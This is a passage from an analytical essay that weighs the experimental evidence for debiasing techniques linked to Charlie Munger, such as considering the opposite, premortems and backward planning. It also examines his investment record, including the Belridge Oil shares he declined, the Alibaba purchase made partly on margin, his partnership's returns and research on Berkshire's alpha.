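The case for arguing against one's own beliefs has firmer experimental support. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied two biases: accepting new evidence on a social issue more readily when it suits one's view, and testing an impression of someone's personality by looking mainly for signs that it is right. The researchers told some people to consider the opposite, gave others material that made the opposite possibility more obvious, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

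Both ways of bringing the opposite to mind corrected the biases better than the appeal to fairness did. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this, because the appeal hinted more plainly at what they wanted. The bias blind spot is a better explanation, since most people already think they are being fair. But when a supporter of the death penalty reads a study showing that it deters murder, asking whether she would have trusted the same methods if the result had been the opposite makes her look at the methods again.

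Munger's praise of Darwin is more useful than a general call for objectivity, perhaps because looking for evidence against a theory is something a person can do.

Considering the opposite could also work simply by making judgements less extreme. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible mechanisms. People may split the difference between their first view and the alternative, or they may become less certain and retreat towards the middle of the scale. Either would temper an exaggerated judgement, but it would also pull someone who was 90% sure of a true statement towards 50%, making her judgement worse.

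The effects in practical settings can be small and inconsistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people whose judgement started from a high score rated a supplier's cost performance at 6.21 on average, compared with 5.75 among those who also considered the opposite. They put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 73.5% on average, compared with 68.2%. Ratings of service hardly differed. The two differences that counted as statistically significant would have narrowly missed the usual standard if the researchers had not predicted their direction.

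### Ten reasons can be worse than two

Anyone who takes the advice seriously will want to find as many counter-arguments as possible. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, suggest that this can strengthen the original belief. They used Baruch Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told most of their students who had won. Some of those students then had to list two ways the other side could have won, and others had to list ten. The table shows how likely the students thought the actual result had been. (In the first experiment the researchers asked about the other side's chances, so the figures here are 100% minus the answers. Students who didn't learn the result estimated one side's chances.)

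| What students learned and did | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn the result | 45% | 48% |
| Learned the result, listed nothing | – | 58% |
| Learned the result, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Learned the result, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives produced about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. They had far more arguments against the result than the other students did, yet they thought it had been more likely. Sanna and colleagues' explanation is that the students found it hard to think of ten alternatives and apparently concluded that there weren't many. In the second experiment, they rated the difficulty at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 among students asked for only two.

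People can reasonably learn something from a fruitless search. If a building inspector spends a day looking for faults and finds one, the building is probably sound. The students' mistake was to ignore the size of the request, since ten would be a lot for almost any battle. Asking for two didn't clearly remove the bias either, because the 54% in the second experiment was statistically indistinguishable from both the 58% and the 48%.

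Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) raises a more basic doubt about whether researchers can trust Sanna's data in this line of work, including data from a closely related paper on hindsight published in the same year. The backfire is plausible, but researchers who had no part in the original experiments need to confirm it.

If people who find it hard to think of reasons conclude that few exist, the premortem could mislead them, because Klein asks each person to write down every reason for failure. Someone who struggles after the third reason may decide that the plan is fairly safe. A team can avoid the problem by asking five people for two reasons each, which could produce ten reasons without tiring anyone. Similarly, someone who works through all 25 of Munger's tendencies alone and finds most of them hard to apply may wrongly conclude that few of them affect their judgement.

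### Starting from the finish

There are a few studies of working backward. In 2016 Wiese, Buehler and Griffin reported four experiments in which people planned a task forward, backward or in no specified order. Those who started from the finished task and listed the steps in reverse predicted they would take longer. In the last experiment, which also compared predictions with actual finishing times, the backward planners were less overoptimistic. They seemed to pay more attention to interruptions and other demands on their time.

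A backward plan for the bakery would start with the first delivery on 1 September. The staff need two weeks before that to practise with the oven, so it has to work by mid-August. The oven needs a stronger electricity supply, so an electrician must come in July, and the owner should book him in May. Someone who began by shopping for ovens might not think of the electrician until the oven arrived.

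In 2017 Park, Lu and Hedgcock found that backward planning also made people more motivated and more hopeful of reaching their goals, made them feel less pressed for time and improved their performance. The advantage was greater for goals that were complicated to plan, apparently because people saw the necessary steps more clearly.

The two papers' findings can both be true, even though one found less optimism and the other found more, because a person can expect a job to take longer and still feel surer of finishing it. Calling both the premortem and backward planning "inversion" hides a difference in their effects. Imagining failure mostly makes people doubt a plan, while working back from success can give them a plan they have better reason to believe in.

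### What avoiding failure leaves out

The bakery's premortem improved the delivery plan without comparing it with any alternative. Suppose the revised plan would earn $75,000 a year and a second shop would earn $150,000 for the same investment. The owner could fix every flaw in the delivery plan and still choose the less profitable business. People who have ruled out the stupid options still have to choose among the rest, even if Farnam Street, a blog that promotes Munger's ideas, is right that "Avoiding stupidity is easier than seeking brilliance."

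Avoidance works best when it means giving up little. In the 1986 speech, Munger said he had never met anyone whose life was made worse by fearing addiction too much. A person who never drinks gives up some pleasure but avoids one way of ruining their life. A bank that refused to lend in order to avoid bad loans would go out of business. Failures caused by inaction are easy to miss because there is often no project to examine and no date when something went wrong.

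Inversion can deal with this if people also apply it to doing nothing. The bakery owner could ask her staff to imagine that she rejected the delivery plan and the bakery closed five years later. They might write that the rent rose, that supermarkets took the morning trade, or that the head baker left for a bigger firm. She could then compare two lists of possible failures, and caution would no longer look risk-free.

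Thinking mainly about what to avoid may also harm well-being. In 1997 Andrew Elliot, Kennon Sheldon and Marcy Church studied students' personal goals over a semester, and found that students with more avoidance goals, such as not being lonely, tended to have lower well-being. Anxious students were also more likely to set such goals, so temperament may explain part of the link. Imagining failure needn't produce an avoidance goal, however. Someone who imagines a bakery failing might decide to train a second baker, which is a goal to do something rather than avoid it.

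Munger never offered inversion as a complete method. Farnam Street quotes him as saying that "many problems can't be solved forward", which implies that others can. In the Coca-Cola exercise, he worked out how the company could grow before asking what might ruin it. When he distrusted the two sets of engineers, he still went to a third for a positive recommendation. The objection that avoiding failure can't pick the best option is therefore a fair criticism of followers who reduce his advice to avoiding stupidity, but not of much of his own practice.

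Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested a procedure that combines the two directions. Before an event, a team discusses what it expects, what result it wants, what could help or hinder it, and what it will do. In an experiment, 119 teams of three tried to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time, and some of them held this discussion first. The results suggest that the discussion improved performance and communication.

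The other teams had no discussion, so the benefit could have come from any of the five questions or just from talking before starting. A factorial experiment could separate these explanations by having some teams discuss only how to succeed, some only how they might fail, some both, and some an unrelated subject for the same length of time. It would also show whether combining forward and backward thinking helps more than either alone or mostly produces the same ideas.

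## Munger's own investment decisions

Munger became a billionaire through his investments, which owed their success to good judgement but also to luck, borrowed money and a very gifted partner. His wealth is therefore imperfect evidence that his method works, though admirers often cite it. His mistakes are a better place to start, because he tried to explain some of them.

### The oil shares he turned down

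Munger tells one such story in the Stripe Press text. Many decades earlier, a broker offered him 300 shares of Belridge Oil, which rarely traded, at $115 each. He thought them "ridiculously underpriced" and bought them with spare cash. The next day the broker offered him 1,500 more at the same price. He declined, partly because he would have had to sell something or borrow $173,000. Within two years Shell bought the company for about $3,700 a share, and Munger reckoned that refusing had cost him about $5.4 million.

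His arithmetic is right. The extra shares would have cost $172,500 and gained $3,585 each, or $5,377,500 in all, before tax and interest.

Munger blames the mistake in part on deprival-superreaction. He doesn't say what he feared losing, but it was presumably the investments he would have had to sell, or the comfort of owing nothing. He also says there was "no risk of loss", though he wrote this after Shell had paid, and hindsight may have made him more certain. But the decision looks poor even without hindsight. He had thought the shares a bargain the day before, and only the source of the money had changed. Even if he had expected the shares only to double in two years, a loan at 10% would have cost him about $36,000 in interest for an expected gain of $172,500.

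Munger's failure to buy more Belridge shares was an error of omission, so it wouldn't show up as a loss in any record of his returns. Belridge would instead look like a great success, because he made 32 times his money on the 300 shares he did buy.

### Borrowing to buy Alibaba

In his late nineties, Munger again had to decide whether to borrow, and this time he made the opposite choice. The Daily Journal Corporation publishes newspapers in California and Arizona and sells software to courts. Munger chaired it for decades, until March 2022, and then continued to manage its investments without pay.

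The company first bought shares in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in early 2021, according to GuruFocus' *Daily Journal Corp BABA Holdings History*. In the last three months of that year it went from 302,060 American depositary shares (which let investors trade a foreign company's shares in the United States) to 602,060, as reported in Bloomberg's *Charlie Munger’s Daily Journal Corp. Nearly Doubles Alibaba Holding* (2022). Then it sold half. Caixin's *Charlie Munger-Linked Firm Unloads Nearly $40 Million in Alibaba Stock* (2022) puts the holding at 300,000 shares by the end of March 2022, worth $32.6 million. (The $40 million in the headline is roughly the fall in the value of the whole holding, which includes the fall in the share price.)

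GuruFocus estimates that the company paid $181 a share on average and has since sold 407,060 shares at an average of $105. By those estimates, it lost about $31 million on those shares.

Some of the money was borrowed. The Daily Journal Corporation (2022) reported borrowing $17 million in the year to September 2021 and another $43 million the following year, mainly to buy securities. Company figures carried by GuruFocus show that it borrowed $37 million of this in the same three months that its Alibaba holding nearly doubled. The company didn't say how much of the borrowed money it spent on Alibaba. By September 2022 it owed about $75 million against securities worth $275.5 million. The debt was a margin loan, secured by the shares, and the company warned that the lender could demand more money if their value fell far enough. Quarterly interest rose from $86,000 to $861,000 within a year.

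In Latticework Investing's transcript of the February 2022 annual meeting, Munger says he doesn't mind "a tiny little bit of margin debt". The company's figures imply that its margin loan had recently more than doubled in a single quarter, from about $32 million to about $69 million.

A year later a shareholder suggested that the falling price had forced him to sell. Munger confirmed the borrowing, but it is unclear whether he was also confirming a forced sale. The loan grew by about $6 million over the nine months after December 2021, which would be odd if the lender had been asking for repayment.

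Munger said he had borrowed because the opportunities were "so ridiculously good", according to Latticework Investing. GuruFocus reports that he sometimes asked himself how much of his net worth to put into a stock that was an absolute cinch, and that his answer was 100% or even 200%. That rule would have made him a lot of money on Belridge. But it works only for someone who can tell which investments are cinches, and Munger seems to have felt much the same about both investments.

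### What he said went wrong

At the 2023 meeting, Munger called Alibaba "one of the worst mistakes I ever made", according to ABC17 News. He said he had never stopped to think that it was still a retailer in what would be a competitive business. Novel Investor's *Lessons from Charlie Munger at the 2023 DJCO Meeting* adds that the company had charmed him and that he had overestimated its future.

But he had thought about the competition by February 2022, when he told shareholders that Alibaba was less entrenched than Apple and that the internet would be very competitive even for a big retailer. The company had finished buying Alibaba shares by then, so his later account may still be true of the purchase. In November 2023, two weeks before he died, he gave different reasons again. University of Maryland's *5 Highlights of Charlie Munger Interview by Becky Quick on CNBC* (2023) quotes him calling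 a block of Alibaba bought for his family his worst trade. He said that Alibaba had been over-hyped and that its founder, Jack Ma, had made mistakes in dealing with the Chinese government.

Munger doesn't name a tendency from his list in any of these explanations. When someone asked at the 2023 meeting which bias was hardest to overcome, he chose denial, but his examples were failing businesses and overpaid fund managers. Other people can easily add the labels. Being charmed sounds like liking/loving, and overestimating the future sounds like overoptimism. Buying more after the price had fallen could be inconsistency-avoidance, though an investor who thinks a share is undervalued should find it more attractive at a lower price.

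The list does contain the right warning for this mistake, since "Do I like this company too much?" follows directly from the second item. But Munger wrote the list, had used some version of it for decades, and bought the shares anyway. He never said whether he skipped it or went through it and saw nothing wrong. He thought he had missed a fact about the business, and a plainer question, such as "Who competes with this company?", seems more likely to have revealed it. Medical checklists that name diseases have a similar advantage over those that name biases.

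Munger also gave a warning that proved wrong. He was an early investor in BYD, a Chinese company that then made mobile phones, and he and the fund manager Li Lu begged its chairman not to go into the car business. In 2022 BYD made more than $2 billion from cars. Munger joked that he deserved credit for trying to talk the chairman out of it, and said the outcome showed that "there's some accident in life".

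The Daily Journal's portfolio did very well under Munger. By his account it began with about $30 million of surplus profit from publishing, and in September 2022, even after the fall in Alibaba, it still had unrealised gains of $120.7 million. Reportify's *The late Charlie Munger said investing in Alibaba was a huge mistake* puts the rise in Alibaba's shares since his death at 74%, which still left them at less than half their 2020 peak. These results don't show whether he had good reasons to buy Alibaba in 2021.

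### Fourteen years of returns

Munger's record as an independent investor comes from the partnership he ran from 1962 to 1975. Buffett published its results in "The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville", a 1984 article for Columbia Business School. The table compares these results with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. The last column shows what the limited partners, the outside investors, received after Munger took his share of the profits.

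| Year | Dow | Partnership | Limited partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | −7.6% | 30.1% | 20.1% |
| 1963 | 20.6% | 71.1% | 47.8% |
| 1964 | 18.7% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
| 1965 | 14.2% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| 1966 | −15.7% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| 1967 | 19.0% | 56.2% | 37.5% |
| 1968 | 7.7% | 40.4% | 27.0% |
| 1969 | −11.6% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 1970 | 8.7% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 1971 | 9.8% | 25.4% | 20.6% |
| 1972 | 18.2% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
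| 1973 | −13.1% | −31.9% | −31.9% |
| 1974 | −23.1% | −31.5% | −31.5% |
| 1975 | 44.4% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Average per year, compounded | 5.0% | 19.8% | 13.7% |

Someone who put $1,000 into the partnership at the start had about $6,000 at the end of 1975, while the same amount in the Dow would have grown to just under $2,000. This is an excellent result, but all of the advantage over the Dow came in the first eight years. From 1970 to 1975 the partnership gained about 10% in total, before Munger's share, while the Dow gained 36%.

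The partnership lost 53% of its value over 1973 and 1974, while the Dow lost 33%. A limited partner who joined at the start of 1973 was still down 19% three years later, even after the recovery of 1975. Buffett says that Munger held very few securities and accepted bigger peaks and valleys as a result. He also says that the investors in his article took far less risk than average, and asks readers to look at how they did in weak markets, but Munger's results in 1973 and 1974 don't fit that description.

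### From a record to a cause

Before Munger took his share, the partnership beat the Dow by an average of about 18 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of about 13 points. If the years were independent and he had no real advantage, a result that strong would occur about once in 150 tries. It is weaker evidence of skill than those odds suggest, because many people manage money and the successful ones attract admirers. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about seven would do as well.

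Buffett raised this objection himself. If 225 million Americans each call a coin flip every morning, and the losers drop out, about 215 of them will have called 20 in a row after 20 days. Some will credit their technique rather than luck. He answered that the successful investors he cited came disproportionately from one "intellectual village", the followers of his teacher Benjamin Graham, who bought shares for less than the underlying business was worth. He also said he had picked these people out years before, not after seeing their results.

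That is a good answer, and it applies to Munger, whom Buffett urged in about 1960 to give up law for investing, but it is incomplete. People read Buffett's list of promising friends because Buffett had become rich, and an investor whose friends had all failed would have had no such article to write. The records also may not all be independent. Munger's friend and business partner Rick Guerin lost 42.1% in 1973 and 34.4% in 1974, much like Munger himself, so the two may have held some of the same shares.

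Even if the article rules out luck, it supports Graham's rule about price and value, which the other investors in it followed. Nothing suggests that they had a checklist of psychological tendencies. Munger hadn't finished his own by then either, since he didn't skim his psychology textbooks until about 1990. He says he would have bought the extra Belridge shares if he had been "psychologically acute" at the time, which implies that he could get rich without being so. His Alibaba investment came after he had finished the list. Two cases can't show that the list did him no good, but the order of events makes it harder to credit the list with his fortune.

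Many other things could explain Munger's returns, including his intelligence, his concentrated bets, the leverage he says he used early in his career, and meeting Buffett. We can't know what his returns would have been without his checklist.

### What Berkshire bought, and with whose money

Berkshire Hathaway is easier to study because its shares have a long public price history. In *Buffett’s Alpha*, Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018) found that from October 1976 to March 2017 Berkshire outperformed Treasury bills by 18.6 percentage points a year, compared with 7.5 for the stock market as a whole.

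Part of the difference came from leverage. They estimate that Berkshire held about $1.70 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money. The same leverage would have raised the whole market's extra return from 7.5% to about 12.7%, which accounts for nearly half of the gap. Berkshire also borrowed unusually cheaply. Its insurance companies collect premiums now and pay claims later, and it can invest the money, called float, in the meantime. Float cost it an average of 1.72% a year, about three percentage points less than the US government paid on its short-term bills.

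Frazzini and colleagues then asked how much of the return came from the kinds of shares Berkshire owned. Shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets have tended to do better than others, as have shares in profitable, stable, growing companies. Safe shares, which move less than the market, have also tended to do better after allowing for their lower risk. The table shows alpha, the yearly return left unexplained, before and after allowing for these characteristics, company size and recent price trends.

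| | Allowing only for market movements | Allowing for the kinds of shares as well |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire's own shares | 13.4% | 5.4% |
| The public shares it owned | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| The private companies it owned | 7.0% | 3.5% |

For the public shares, almost nothing is left. A computer that bought cheap, safe, high-quality shares would have done about as well as Buffett's selections, at least before trading costs. For Berkshire as a whole, the remaining 5.4% isn't statistically significant, but its margin of error is about seven points either way, so a good deal of unexplained skill could be hiding there. (Frazzini and colleagues work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.)

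The judgement behind the record still matters. Buffett was buying such shares decades before academics published the formulas, and in 1976 someone would still have had to decide what a computer should search for. However, the study attributes the whole record to Buffett and doesn't try to separate out Munger's contribution.

Sticking to the strategy was also hard. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44% while the market gained 32%. Many fund managers would have lost their clients or given up. Holding on meant ignoring the social proof of a booming market, in line with Munger's list. Berkshire's structure also helped, because its shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but, unlike a fund's clients, can't demand their money back from the company.

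Holding on isn't always a sign of good judgement either. Munger knew many Berkshire shareholders who never sold a share after enormous gains. He allowed that some of this was rational calculation, but thought the strongest irrational reason was deprival-superreaction, meaning that they couldn't bear to own less. An investor who holds for that reason earns the same return as one who has thought it through, so telling them apart would require the reasons each gave at the time, including those for turning down shares like the 1,500 in Belridge.
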